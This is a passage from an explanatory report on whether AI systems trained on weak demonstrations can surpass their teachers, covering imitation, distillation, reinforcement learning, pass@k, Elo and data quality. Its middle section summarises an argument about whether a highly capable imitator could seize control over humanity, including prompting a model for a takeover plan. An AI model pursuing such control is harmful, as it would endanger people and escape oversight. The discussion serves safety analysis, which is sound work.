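# What Training Data Quality Reveals About a System's Capacity to Exceed Its Teachers

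## What it means for a system to exceed its demonstrations

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a chess model on games between people rated no higher than 1000 on the website Lichess. The model plays at a rating of about 1500.

Many AI systems learn from recorded examples of a person or another model doing a task. Each example is called a demonstration, the person or model doing the task is the teacher, and the system that learns from the example is the student. When a student ends up better than its teachers, a forecaster has to decide whether this is the start of a long improvement or a one-time gain that more training will not extend. It helps to know what the student trained on, what "better" means in the comparison, and in what sense the data were good or bad.

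### What the student trains on

In imitation learning, developers train a model to reproduce demonstrations. In chess, for example, training makes the model more likely to choose the move a human played in a given position. The procedure doesn't score how good that move was, so it trains the model to copy blunders as well as winning sacrifices. Language models get most of their early training this way, by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text that people wrote.

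In distillation, the teacher is a model. In *Lecture 7* of a course on training language models, Lambert distinguishes two uses of the word. In the older, technical use, the student learns to match the teacher's full set of probabilities over possible next tokens. In the everyday use, developers train one model on text that a stronger one wrote. Lambert derives the everyday version from the technical one, and the result is ordinary imitation with machine-written demonstrations.

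Reinforcement learning (RL) replaces the demonstrations with the student's own attempts. Each attempt gets a score, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The score is often a verifiable reward, which comes from an automatic check, such as whether a game was won, a final answer is correct, or a program passes its tests. *On-Policy Distillation*, a technical post by the AI company Thinking Machines, compares RL to learning chess by playing without a coach. The player sees the result of each game but not which moves produced it. Distillation is more like watching a grandmaster play excellent moves in positions a novice rarely reaches.

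Imitation is weak when the student makes an early mistake the teacher never makes, because the student is then in a situation the demonstrations do not show and is more likely to err again. Lambert gives the standard bound on the resulting loss. If the student errs at rate ε per step in situations the teacher visits, its total loss over L steps can grow in proportion to εL². The loss grows only in proportion to εL if the teacher corrects the student on the student's own attempts. On-policy distillation does roughly this by having the teacher grade every token the student produces.

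When forecasting whether a system will exceed its teachers, the source of the training target probably matters more than who generates the attempts. On-policy distillation trains a student on its own attempts but still pulls it towards the teacher's behaviour. Reinforcement learning (RL) on a game can instead use winning as the target, which doesn't come from a teacher. Developers commonly use imitation first and RL afterwards, so a finished system's lead over its human demonstrators may come from either stage.

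### Temperature, pass@k and Elo

A trained model assigns a probability to each option, and temperature controls how closely its choices follow those probabilities. Sampling at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose a chess model gives three moves 50%, 30% and 20%. At temperature 1 it plays them at those rates. At 0.5 the first move's share rises to 66%, at 0.1 it passes 99%, and near zero the model plays only that move. Temperature can therefore determine whether a model exceeds its teachers. The chess model that reached a rating of 1500 did so at a temperature of 0.001, and it passed its teachers only at low temperatures.

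For tasks with a checkable answer, the basic measure is pass@1, the ordinary success rate. Pass@k is the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, derive it in two steps. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

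A model that solves a problem on 4% of its attempts has a 56% chance of solving it at least once in 20 attempts, and a 98% chance in 100.

For a whole test, the evaluator computes pass@k for each problem and then averages the results. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, point out that the order matters because the formula is not linear. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) gives an example in which one model solves three problems with probabilities 0.001, 0.7 and 0.9, and another solves them with probabilities 0.05, 0.1 and 0.25. Their pass@1 scores are 53% and 13%, but the second model leads from k = 11 onwards, and at k = 20 it scores 84% against the first model's 67%. (Applying the formula to the first model's 53% average would instead give almost 100%.) A student can therefore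 score well above its teacher on single attempts but below it when both get many attempts.

Pass@k cannot show that p is zero, even when every attempt fails. Wang and colleagues put the upper end of the 95% confidence range for p at about 2.3% after 128 attempts with no success. Pass@k also describes only the current model, and Milletarì and Kundu write that it "neither predicts nor bounds" what the model could do after training.

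Games have no answer key, only opponents, so evaluators use ratings. On the Elo scale, a player rated R_A who meets a player rated R_B has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. For a 1500 player against a 1000 player the exponent is −1.25, ten to that power is about 0.056, and the expected score is 1/1.056, or 95%. Lichess uses Glicko-2, a relative of Elo that also tracks the uncertainty of each rating, but a gap means roughly the same thing. Only gaps within one pool of players mean anything, and a Lichess 1500 is not the same strength as a 1500 on the international federation's list.

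### Better than which teacher?

When a system has several teachers, "better than the teachers" can mean more than one thing. *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023) sets out four standards, each comparing the system's mean squared error with a different benchmark. The following example shows how the standards differ when three teachers and a system each estimate four quantities.

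| Question | Truth | Teacher A | Teacher B | Teacher C | Averaged answer | Closest teacher | System |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 26 | 15 | 19 | 20 | 19 | 23 |
| 2 | 40 | 39 | 46 | 35 | 40 | 39 | 37 |
| 3 | 60 | 55 | 61 | 67 | 61 | 61 | 63 |
| 4 | 80 | 84 | 74 | 85 | 81 | 84 | 77 |
| Mean squared error | | 19.5 | 24.5 | 25 | 0.5 | 4.75 | 9 |

Cunningham's standards then give these results:

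| Standard | The system's error must be no larger than | Threshold | System (9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | the average of the teachers' individual errors | 23 | passes |
| Medium | the error of the teachers' averaged answer | 0.5 | fails |
| Strong | the error of the best single teacher | 19.5 | passes |
| Super-strong | the error of the best teacher on each question | 4.75 | fails |

This system beats every one of its teachers, and yet anyone with a pocket calculator could beat the system by averaging the teachers' answers.

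Either the medium or the strong standard can be the harder one to meet, as Cunningham notes. Suppose Teacher A overshot every answer by 1, and Teachers B and C both overshot by 6. The mean squared error would be about 19 for the averaged answer and 1 for Teacher A. The system, with its error still at 9, would pass the medium standard but fail the strong one.

Cunningham thinks imitation can easily meet the first three standards by removing noise and pooling expertise, but that the super-strong standard would require filling in gaps between what different people know, having better prior assumptions than people do, or using knowledge that people apply but can't state. The averaged answer in the table is an exception. It meets the super-strong standard, scoring 0.5 against a threshold of 4.75, because the teachers' errors fall on both sides of the truth and cancel. Cunningham's view looks correct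 where answers are simply right or wrong, because a vote can then only return an answer that some teacher gave.

The research literature mostly uses the strong standard. Zhang and colleagues define "transcendence" as scoring higher on average than the best expert who contributed to the data, and *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same definition. Popular claims that a model "beats humans" are often weaker. Cunningham discusses a model whose summaries human raters preferred to human-written ones 70% of the time, and notes that the human writers may not have been trying to produce what the raters rewarded. Many benchmarks also treat people's answers as correct, which limits what any of the four standards can detect.

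### Three things called data quality

A claim that a system did well despite poor training data can describe three different situations. The demonstrators may lack skill. Their demonstrations may lack variety, with everyone using the same method or making the same mistakes. Or the data may lack coverage, so that many situations the task can produce never appear. A thousand games in which one grandmaster repeats a favourite opening show great skill but little variety or coverage. Random legal moves show no skill, but they reach positions that no sensible player would.

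*A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) measures two of these, skill and coverage, separately. It measures skill by the average score of the recorded runs and coverage by the number of distinct pairs of situation and action, each scaled against a reference. Across 6,750 training runs in six simulated environments, plain imitation did well when skill was high, while a family of algorithms that also learn from the recorded rewards needed wide coverage.

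In an extreme case from job scheduling, *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) found that coverage mattered more than the quality of the recorded schedules, and that random solutions made useful training data. The paper attributes this to two features of scheduling: the reward matches the final objective exactly, and every solution takes the same number of steps. The student also needs rewards to learn from, because an imitation learner given random schedules would learn to schedule at random.

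More skillful demonstrations can also cover fewer situations. *DiscoDemo* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used several methods to generate 3,000 successful demonstrations each for robot tasks such as stacking cubes and inserting pegs, then trained the same robot-control model on each set. A generator trained with RL and rewarded only for success tended to settle on one direct solution. The student trained on its demonstrations finished fastest when it succeeded, but recovered badly once it drifted off that path. Adding a reward for finding different successful solutions produced a student that succeeded 62% of the time in simulation, against 40% for the strongest competing method. Variety and coverage both increased, so the comparison does not show which one caused the improvement. *Geometric Entropy* (2026), however, reports that differences between demonstrated paths help imitation up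 to a point and then hurt it.

Variety can even substitute for skill. Abreu and colleagues simulated experts who each got only 20% of a set of invented facts right and made independent errors. A language model trained on the writings of 100 such experts, and run at temperature zero, answered more than 80% of the questions correctly. (The study calls the 20% figure "coverage", but it is skill in this report's terms.) A forecaster who hears that a student far outperformed weak teachers should therefore ask how many teachers there were and whether they made the same mistakes.

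### Two shapes of one curve

Suppose a developer keeps training a student and plots its advantage over its teachers against the amount of further training. If the gain is bounded, the curve approaches a limit set by the training data or the starting model. If the improvement is open-ended, the curve keeps rising until the student reaches the best performance the task allows. The headroom is the difference between the teachers' performance and that best possible performance.

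Two invented curves illustrate the difficulty. Each gives a student's lead over its teacher, in Elo points, after t units of further training. Both students start level with their teachers. The bounded curve is 120 × (1 − 6^(−t)), and the open-ended one is 100 × log₂(1 + t) as long as there is room to improve.

| Further training (t) | Bounded gain | Open-ended improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
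| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 119 | 200 |
| 7 | 120 | 300 |

An evaluator who tests the student only at t = 1 finds a lead of 100 points in either case. That result doesn't show how the curve behaves beyond t = 1.

A second measurement at t = 3 would separate these two curves, but it would not distinguish bounded from open-ended curves in general. A bounded curve with a distant limit, 1,000 × (1 − 0.9^t), also passes through 100 at t = 1. At t = 3 it reaches 271, well above the open-ended curve, which stays lower until t is above 1,000. Slowing growth is not a reliable sign of a limit either, since the open-ended curve in the table slows from the start.

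How far a student appears to exceed its teachers also depends on the scale. A student that improves from 500 to 800 Elo points above its teachers raises its expected score against them only from 95% to 99%, so its progress looks nearly finished on a plot of expected score even though its rating is still rising.

Real training curves have many points but leave some of the same doubt. Thinking Machines trained a small language model on worked solutions from a larger one. After 400,000 training prompts, the small model scored 60% on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems. After an initial stretch, its score had risen linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts. Extending that line gives 70% at about 2 million prompts, but the company notes that this requires the trend to continue that far without stalling.

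## The case that passing the teachers yields only a limited gain

A single test result can't show whether a student that has passed its teachers will keep improving or level off, so the case for a limited gain has to rest on how the student got ahead. Most of the arguments concern imitation, where demonstrations are the student's only source of skill. One argument is a theorem, and another extends to reinforcement learning but has a weaker conclusion.

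### The averaging argument

1. A perfect imitator gives each answer as often as its demonstrators do, taken together.
2. If every demonstrator has equal weight on every question, the imitator's expected score is the plain average of theirs.
3. An average is never higher than its highest member.
4. So a perfect imitator cannot beat its best demonstrator.

Zhang and colleagues prove this for k experts. Write f_i(y|x) for the probability that expert i gives answer y to question x. A student that minimises the usual prediction loss on unlimited data ends up with the mixture

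f̄(y|x) = (1/k) Σ f_i(y|x).

Let R(f) be the average reward that f earns on the test questions. Expected reward is a weighted sum of the answer probabilities, so the reward of the mixture is the average of the experts' rewards:

R(f̄) = (1/k) Σ R(f_i) ≤ max R(f_i).

An imitator trained on three chess players who find the best move 30%, 40% and 50% of the time therefore finds it 40% of the time. In the proof, the imitator has unlimited data and can learn any function. It falls short of the best player because it also learns the other players' mistakes perfectly.

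One objection is that real systems seldom meet the theorem's assumptions. For example, it assumes sampling at temperature 1, but developers often run models at lower temperatures, which makes the output less like an average of the teachers and more like a vote among them.

Equal weighting fails as well, because people write more about what they know. Abreu and colleagues analyse the case of two experts, a and b. Let r_a and r_b be their expected rewards on a question, and g_a and g_b the shares of the answers to it that each of them wrote. At temperature 1, the imitator's lead over the average of the two experts is

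½ E[(r_a − r_b)(g_a − g_b)],

which is positive when the better expert on a question tends to have written more of the answers. To beat the better expert overall, the expectation must also exceed the gap between the two experts' total scores. Suppose a test is half law and half medicine. A lawyer gets 90% of the law questions and 50% of the medical ones right, and a doctor does the reverse, so each scores 70%. If both write equally about both subjects, the imitator scores 70% too. If each writes 80% of the answers in their own field, it scores 82%.

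The theorem also assumes that all the experts answer the same range of questions and that this range includes everything on the test. In chess this assumption fails after about move 15, when almost every position is new. The theorem then no longer applies, because the student has to generalise from similar positions.

Defenders of the limited-gain view can reply that the first two ways around the theorem also have limits. Reweighting cannot make an imitator more accurate than the best expert on each question, which caps it at 90% in the example. A vote can exceed that cap, but only if the voters make different mistakes, and Abreu and colleagues note that non-experts often share misconceptions. More training on the same demonstrations changes neither limit. The reply is weaker for questions that no expert answered, because the limit then depends on how well the student generalises.

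The chess experiments are consistent with a limited gain. Zhang and colleagues trained one model on players rated up to 1000 and another on players rated up to 1300, and both reached about 1500. A third, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass its teachers. The proposed explanation is that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player who does. Consistent with this, the moves in the higher-rated data were less varied in common positions. But all three were small models that were given the list of moves and not the board, and the experiment doesn't rule out that such models can't get much beyond 1500 whatever their training data.

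### The information argument

1. Demonstrations contain only what the teachers knew or did.
2. Training on demonstrations is a way of processing them, and processing cannot add information about the task.
3. A student gets ahead by removing errors and pooling knowledge that the data already held, and it can do this only once for each piece of information.
4. So the gain ends when the student has extracted everything useful from the demonstrations.

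The second premise is the data-processing inequality, a standard theorem. Let M be the truth about the task, D the demonstrations, and Y anything computed from D alone. Then I(M;Y) ≤ I(M;D), where I measures how much information one quantity gives about another.

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, apply similar reasoning to models that learn from their own output. Suppose a model with output distribution Q generates the training data for a successor with distribution R. The successor's expected loss is

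H(Q) + KL(Q‖R).

The first term, the entropy of Q, doesn't depend on the successor. The second measures how far R is from Q and is zero only when they are equal, so the ideal successor is an exact copy of Q. Training on finite samples also tends to reduce diversity. In a simplified model, each generation adopts the frequencies it finds in N samples from the last one. The chance that two random outputs differ is then multiplied on average by 1 − 1/N each generation. With N = 1,000, about 37% of the original diversity is left after 1,000 generations.

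Models can still sometimes improve by training on their own answers. Huang and Block (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, accept that this cannot create information the model lacks, and explain the gain as "sharpening". Language models are often better at judging answers than at producing them, so a model can pick out the answers it judges good and train itself to give those more often. On this account, the gain should stop once the model reliably produces the answers it already rates highest.

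The best objection is probably the one in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026). The classical theorems assume an observer with unlimited computing power. Such an observer would know perfect play from the rules of chess alone, but any real player has to work it out and learns something by doing so. One of the paper's examples is AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength from the rules and self-play, without any human games.

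They also tested the idea on rows of 64 cells. Each cell is on or off and updates by a fixed rule based on its own state and those of its two neighbours. They ran three rules for 48 steps from random starting rows and trained language models to predict the final row from the first. With one rule, the model soon predicted perfectly. With another, the results were effectively random for the model, and it learned almost nothing. With the third, its predictions improved slowly as it learned more structure. All three rules are equally short and took the same amount of computation to run, so computation can create something to learn but doesn't always.

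Zenil and colleagues concede much of this. They describe a list of n entries that are all 0 except for a single 1. The whole list fixes the position of the 1, but a student that can inspect only b entries learns on average

log₂ n − ((n − b)/n) log₂(n − b)

bits about it. For a list of 1,024 entries, inspecting half gives 5.5 of the available 10 bits. More computation brings the student closer to the ceiling without raising it. The trouble for the limited-gain view is that the ceiling may lie far above the teachers, and the inequality gives no clue as to how far.

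The information argument still supports a narrower claim, that imitation provides no way to tell a better answer from a merely different one. Zenil and colleagues accept that a system can keep improving on data it generates itself if something independent checks the results, such as the rules of a game or a proof checker. The argument therefore gives good reason to expect limits on repeated self-imitation, but little reason to expect them on RL with a verifiable reward.

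### Cohen's argument about imitators

Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, ask whether a very advanced imitator of humans could cause human extinction. In outline, they argue:

1. No person has ever gained total control over humanity.
2. An imitator that did so would be easy to tell apart from a person.
3. A very advanced imitator would be hard to tell apart from a person.
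4. So a very advanced imitator would probably not gain total control over humanity.

The same reasoning applies to any other feat beyond human reach. An imitator could still do things people haven't done yet, since mathematicians prove new theorems and a good imitator of mathematicians would too.

One objection is that predicting what people write can take more skill than writing it. Finzi and colleagues use the example of a murder mystery. The author can choose the murderer first and plant the clues afterwards, but a model has to solve the case to predict the name before the detective reveals it. In a small experiment, they generated sequences of symbols from a table of probabilities and hid part of the table from the model. The model learned to infer the hidden part from the sequence so far, although the program that generated the data never had to infer anything.

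A developer might then try to bring out such hidden skill by asking the model to continue a story about a superintelligence. Responding to a version of this worry raised by the writer Gwern Branwen, Cohen and Hutter argue that the imitator would continue the story as a human author would, and a human author can't write a plan for taking over the world that would work.

That reply seems right about what a faithful imitator would do, but it leaves open what the imitator could do after different training. A model may have learned to infer things its teachers never inferred, and RL could later reward it for using that ability. Cohen and Hutter exempt RL agents from their conclusion because developers train those agents "to be as competent as possible, not as human-like as possible". If a developer adds RL after imitation, their argument applies only to the model before RL.

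### The discovery argument

1. Up to the teachers' level, demonstrations show the student solutions that someone has already found.
2. Beyond that level, the student has to find solutions by trying things and checking the results.
3. Finding a solution costs far more than copying one.
4. So progress should slow once the student passes its teachers.

Teenagers learn in a year or two the calculus that took mathematicians generations to develop. For AI systems, part of the difference in cost is easy to calculate. If a student succeeds with probability p, a pass-or-fail reward carries on average

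−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. That is one bit when the student succeeds half the time, 0.08 bits when it succeeds once in 100 attempts and 0.01 bits when it succeeds once in 1,000. A written demonstration, by contrast, gives the student something to learn from at every token. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) puts the difference at a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000 in the information a model can learn from per hour of training.

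Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* finds a similar imbalance in benchmark results for OpenAI's reasoning models. Developers can improve such a model's answers with more RL or by letting it compute for longer before it answers, but it typically took 10,000 times more RL to match the gain from 100 times more computation at answer time. Ord expects increases on that scale to become impractical soon, because the rapid early gains came from a very low starting point. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the evidence on how RL scales is thin and that the cost of reaching a given capability falls fast.

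Even if Ord's figures are right and RL needs far more computation than imitation, the gap may not be growing. If RL always needed 10,000 times as much computation as imitation for the same improvement, each tenfold increase in computation would still bring as much progress as before. The discovery argument holds only if each new advance is harder to find than the last. That is plausible when successes become rarer, since going from one success in 100 attempts to one in 1,000 cuts the information per attempt by a factor of seven. Developers can avoid some of this loss by choosing problems that the student solves about half the time, as long as they can find enough of them.

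Self-play solves that problem automatically, because a student that plays an equally strong copy of itself wins about half its games at any level. The result of a game is therefore as informative for a champion as for a beginner, but someone trying to cure a disease has no equally matched opponent to play against.

The discovery argument should therefore hold better in medicine than in board games. Even in medicine, it implies slower progress rather than a ceiling, and an advantage that keeps growing slowly is still open-ended improvement.

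### How far its supporters take it

Several researchers who describe a limit apply it only to imitation. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues warn that expert data "may impose a ceiling" on systems trained to copy it. They add that RL can in principle take a system past human ability, and they introduce AlphaGo Zero, a Go program trained by RL alone. Silver made a similar case in 2025 with the RL researcher Richard Sutton. According to Crouse (2025), in *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?*, they wrote that the knowledge available from human data in mathematics, coding and science was "rapidly approaching a limit", and proposed that AI agents learn from their own experience.

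Zhang and colleagues are similarly careful about their chess result, writing that removing errors gives no evidence that a model can produce solutions a human expert could not devise. This claim covers only error removal and leaves open what other kinds of training can do. A broader version of the limited-gain view holds that RL, too, is limited by what the base model can already do.

### What the view predicts

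The arguments lead to different predictions depending on how the developer continues training.

| Further training | Prediction if the gain is limited | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| More imitation of the same demonstrations | The lead levels off | The lead keeps growing after the student has stopped getting better at predicting the demonstrations |
| Imitation of the student's own outputs, with no outside check | Little further gain, and less varied outputs | Each generation clearly beats the one before |
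| Imitation of additional teachers who make the same mistakes | Little further gain | A large gain on the questions those teachers get wrong |
| RL with a verifiable reward | Each further improvement costs more once the student passes its teachers | The cost of improvement does not change at the teachers' level |

The last prediction is the hardest to test, because further improvement takes more resources as most systems get better, regardless of who taught them. A flattening performance curve is therefore weak evidence for the discovery argument. The evidence would be stronger if the curve bent near the teachers' level, and bent at a higher level when the developer started again with better teachers.

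## The case that passing the teachers can lead to continuing improvement

Researchers who expect a student to keep improving after it passes its teachers give two reasons. Some think a model can go beyond people by getting better at predicting what they write. Others think demonstrations only give a model a start, and that it learns the rest by trying things and seeing what works. These claims need separate evidence, because a Go program that beats champions after millions of games against itself doesn't show how far prediction can go, and a model that has only learned to predict text doesn't show what it could learn by trial and error.

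### Asking for a wiser person

In a 2023 interview, Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, disagreed with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's suggestion that a model trained to predict people might match them but never surpass them. He argued that to predict text well, a model has to learn what produces it, including the writers' thoughts, feelings and ideas. A model that knows how people's characteristics shape their behaviour could also guess how someone with an unusual combination of them would behave. A user could then ask what a person of great insight, wisdom and capability would do, and the model could work out an answer even if no such person existed. Sutskever expected this to work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree".

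However, training doesn't test this kind of extrapolation. Suppose two models predict all existing human text equally well but disagree about what a wiser person would do. Their losses are identical, so training gives no reason to prefer the model with the better answer. Cohen and Hutter's reply about stories of a superintelligence applies here too, since the model might answer only as an ordinary author imagines a genius would.

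Sutskever's method looks more promising for small steps. A model trained on the work of weak, average and strong mathematicians has examples of how the work changes with skill, and it might extend the trend a little further. But if it extended the trend in the wrong direction, nothing in the data would correct it.

### When predicting is harder than writing

*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) argues that predicting text can be harder than writing it. Its example is a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the primes themselves. The writer can multiply 89 by 97 to get 8,633. A model is given 8,633 first and has to find the factors, which by hand means trying one prime after another until the 24th, 89, divides it. Yudkowsky doesn't expect language models to manage this with large primes. Like Finzi and colleagues' murder mystery, the example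 shows only that prediction can be the harder task.

Records of events are a more useful case, because the writer only has to report what happened. AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2026) gives the example of doctors who write case histories of a new disease without understanding it. Suppose half of the patients with a cough later develop a fever, and the doctors see no pattern. A model that sees no pattern either gives fever a probability of 50%, and its average loss on that prediction is 1 bit. Now suppose half of the patients work with bats, and that 90% of those patients develop a fever but only 10% of the others do. A model that finds this pattern reduces its loss to

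−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.47 bits.

Training therefore favours a model that finds the pattern, even though no doctor noticed it.

In a reply to Yudkowsky's post, the researcher Jan Kulveit objected that we can infer very little about what a system will actually do from what its loss function favours. Yudkowsky answered that he was responding to people who think a model trained to imitate human text can't become smarter than the text. His argument succeeds against that claim, but it doesn't show that any particular model will become smarter than its training text.

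A model can also predict well without finding the underlying rule. If Anyone Builds It's *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, a page accompanying a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, describes an imaginary AI trained on texts from before 1601. The AI has to predict where the astronomer Tycho Brahe will next record Mars, so it would benefit from working out how planets move, which Brahe never did. But the page mentions studies in which language models trained on orbits failed to apply Newtonian mechanics. Ancient astronomers similarly predicted the planets' movements fairly well with a system of circles upon circles that got the causes wrong.

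### Better assumptions and tacit knowledge

Cunningham suggests two further ways in which a predictor could surpass the people it learned from. The first is by making better assumptions about the world. Two observers with the same data can reach different conclusions because they fill the gaps differently. Someone who assumes that a planet's next position will resemble the nearest recorded one will miss a cycle in its movement, while a model that expects regular patterns may find it. Cunningham cites 1950s research in which simple linear formulas beat experts at clinical judgments based on a few cues, but knew of no clear case of a language model beating people this way.

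Even if a model found such a cycle, a user might not benefit from asking about it. Cunningham compares two prompts about Venus. If the user asks where Venus will be on a certain date, the model should give the answer a person would give, mistakes included. If the user instead starts a record of where observers saw Venus on that date, the model should complete it with its own prediction of the position.

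Rewording the prompt works less well for decisions. A developer could have a medical model complete a patient's record once for each drug and then choose the drug with the best predicted outcome. But if doctors gave the strongest drug only to the sickest patients, the patients who took it will have died more often than other patients. A model that predicts the records accurately will then make the drug look harmful, unless the records also show how sick each patient was.

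Cunningham's other mechanism is tacit knowledge, which people use in their judgments but cannot put into words. For example, many people can recognise a persuasive slogan but can't write one. In a simplified case, suppose readers respond to three features of a slogan, each scored +1 if present and −1 if absent:

persuasiveness = 3 × (rhymes) − 2 × (is long) + 1 × (names the product).

A copywriter who wrongly thinks longer slogans work better will write a long rhyming slogan that names the product, and it scores 2. A model that has learned to predict readers' reactions can try all eight combinations of these three features and pick the short version, which scores 6.

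In this case developers can extract the knowledge by searching through options as above or by using the predicted reactions as a reward for RL. But the gain is limited because no slogan can score above 6. If the readers are also wrong about what would persuade them in practice, the model will learn their mistake. Tacit knowledge can raise a model from what people can produce to what they can recognise, which may be a large improvement, but no further.

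### Copying a learner

*You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (Byrnes, 2026) gives a different reason to doubt that prediction alone can support continuing improvement. Byrnes considers a program that learns the video game Breakout by trial and error, improving over a million steps. A developer trains an imitator on the full record and then freezes its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. To imitate the program's further progress, the imitator would have to reproduce with fixed weights what the program achieved by changing its own. Byrnes thinks this is impossible in practice, and that a language model can likewise imitate a person as they are today, but not the years of learning through which they would build a new field of knowledge.

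Some readers replied that a model can write down what it works out and read it back later, building on earlier steps without any change to its weights. Byrnes answers that notes are useful only to a reader who can understand them, and proposes a test. A developer would remove everything related to linear algebra from a model's training data, give the trained model textbooks on the subject, and see whether it could go beyond them. Byrnes predicts that it would fail, but nobody had run the experiment.

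Byrnes's objection doesn't apply to systems that keep changing their weights in response to results, such as AlphaZero, which Byrnes gives as an example of real learning.

### Learning from results

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that further progress needs data that improve as the student does. A student's own attempts provide such data, because a stronger student reaches situations that a weaker one never would. Their example from mathematics is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes proofs for a computer to check. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more by working with the proof checker, so people supplied only about 0.1% of the total.

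The teachers' level need not matter. Suppose a student solves a certain kind of problem on 1% of its attempts, and each round of training triples the odds of success. The odds rise from 1 to 99 to 243 to 99 after five rounds, a success rate of 71%. This result depends on the student's own success rate and on having a reliable check, but not on how often the teachers succeed.

By the same calculation, progress could stop on problems the student never solves, because tripling odds of zero leaves them at zero. For improvement to continue, practice on problems the student sometimes solves has to help it start solving others.

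The student also needs someone or something to recognise its successes. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (Wei, 2025) points out that checking an answer is often much easier than finding one. A sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check. A team of engineers may need years to build a large website, but anyone can quickly see whether it works. A check can therefore be reliable even for answers that its designers could not have produced. Wei predicts that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify.

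For training, Wei lists five properties of a good check:

- People agree on what counts as a good answer.
- Each check takes a few seconds at most.
- Many checks can run at the same time.
- The score closely follows the quality of the answer.
- The score ranks answers instead of only passing or failing them.

Silver and Sutton add that it matters whether a reward comes from a person's opinion of a proposal or from its results. An expert can read a cake recipe and guess how good the cake will be, or someone can bake it and eat it. If the reward is the expert's opinion, the student can't discover recipes that the expert underrates. Silver and Sutton call this limit an "impenetrable ceiling", and the same limit applies to tacit knowledge. The person who eats the cake can recognise a better one without knowing anything about baking.

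### Tasks without a good check

Many important tasks lack some of Wei's five properties. Wei points out that checking every fact in an essay can take longer than writing it, and that anyone can propose a new diet in a few seconds, but finding out whether it is good for people takes years.

Silver and Sutton respond that the world is full of measurable results, such as exam scores, heart rates and carbon dioxide levels, and that users' feedback could help a system choose which to pursue. This widens the range of tasks a student can learn from, but it doesn't make the results arrive sooner. Silver and Sutton accept that new drugs will still need real-world trials, and suggest that these delays may naturally slow AI's self-improvement.

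A check's errors also do more harm as tasks get harder. Suppose a check accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones. If the student is right half the time, 95% of the accepted answers are correct. If the student is right 1% of the time, only 17% are, and training on the accepted answers would mostly reinforce mistakes. A check that works well at the teachers' level could therefore fail beyond it, where the student's first successes are rare and the teachers may not be able to spot the errors.

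Developers might avoid the problem by training on tasks with good checks and relying on the skills to carry over to other tasks. Sutskever gave some reason to doubt this in a later interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (2025). He said that models generalise "dramatically worse than people", and compared them to a student who practises 10,000 hours for programming competitions. In his comparison, another student who also does very well, but after only 100 hours of practice, is likely to have the better career. If Sutskever is right, RL could take models far past people in mathematics and programming while helping much less elsewhere. Poor generalisation would also weaken the argument from 2023, which relied on a model extrapolating from ordinary people to a wiser person.

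### Predictions and points of dispute

If prediction alone is enough, a model that has only learned to predict human text should eventually give correct answers that no contributor knew and that no vote among them would produce. Its lead over the contributors should grow as its predictions improve. On the limited-gain view, better prediction mainly brings the model closer to what the contributors would have said. The two views differ less than they seem to, because a fixed collection of text contains only so much to learn. Even an enormous lead from prediction would be limited unless people keep adding new records.

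The argument from results differs more sharply from the limited-gain view. It implies that better demonstrations should help a student start higher or learn faster but make little difference to its final level. Reaching the teachers' level should not in itself make further improvement harder, but improvement should stall or go wrong if developers remove the check.

The success of the best current models doesn't settle the matter. If Anyone Builds It notes that AI has begun to do new mathematical work and to outperform mathematicians in some ways, but either imitation or RL could be responsible. The evidence needs to address more specific questions:

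1. When an imitator beats its teachers, how much of its lead remains after accounting for averaging and pooled expertise?
2. If a model can predict something better than people can, can developers get it to use that ability when asked?
3. Does RL give a model abilities that its base model lacked, or does it make rare successes more common?
4. Do the teachers' skill and the variety of their demonstrations affect the student's final level, or only how quickly it gets there?
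5. Does each improvement start to cost more near the teachers' level, or does the cost depend on the task?
6. Do skills learned on tasks with reliable checks carry over to tasks without them?
7. How much headroom does the task leave, and could an evaluator's test detect performance that far above the teachers?

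## How much imitation alone can add by averaging and combining many demonstrators

When an imitator outperforms the people it learned from, its advantage may come entirely from pooling what they already knew. Abreu and colleagues describe three ways this can happen. The imitator can average out people's errors, answer each question as the relevant specialist would, or combine knowledge that was spread across several people. Each method depends on a different feature of the data and stops producing gains at a different point.

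### Averaging out errors

Suppose 101 people answer a yes-or-no question. Each has a 60% chance of being right, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if at least 51 of them are, which has a probability of

Σ C(101, j) × 0.6^j × 0.4^(101−j) ≈ 0.98,

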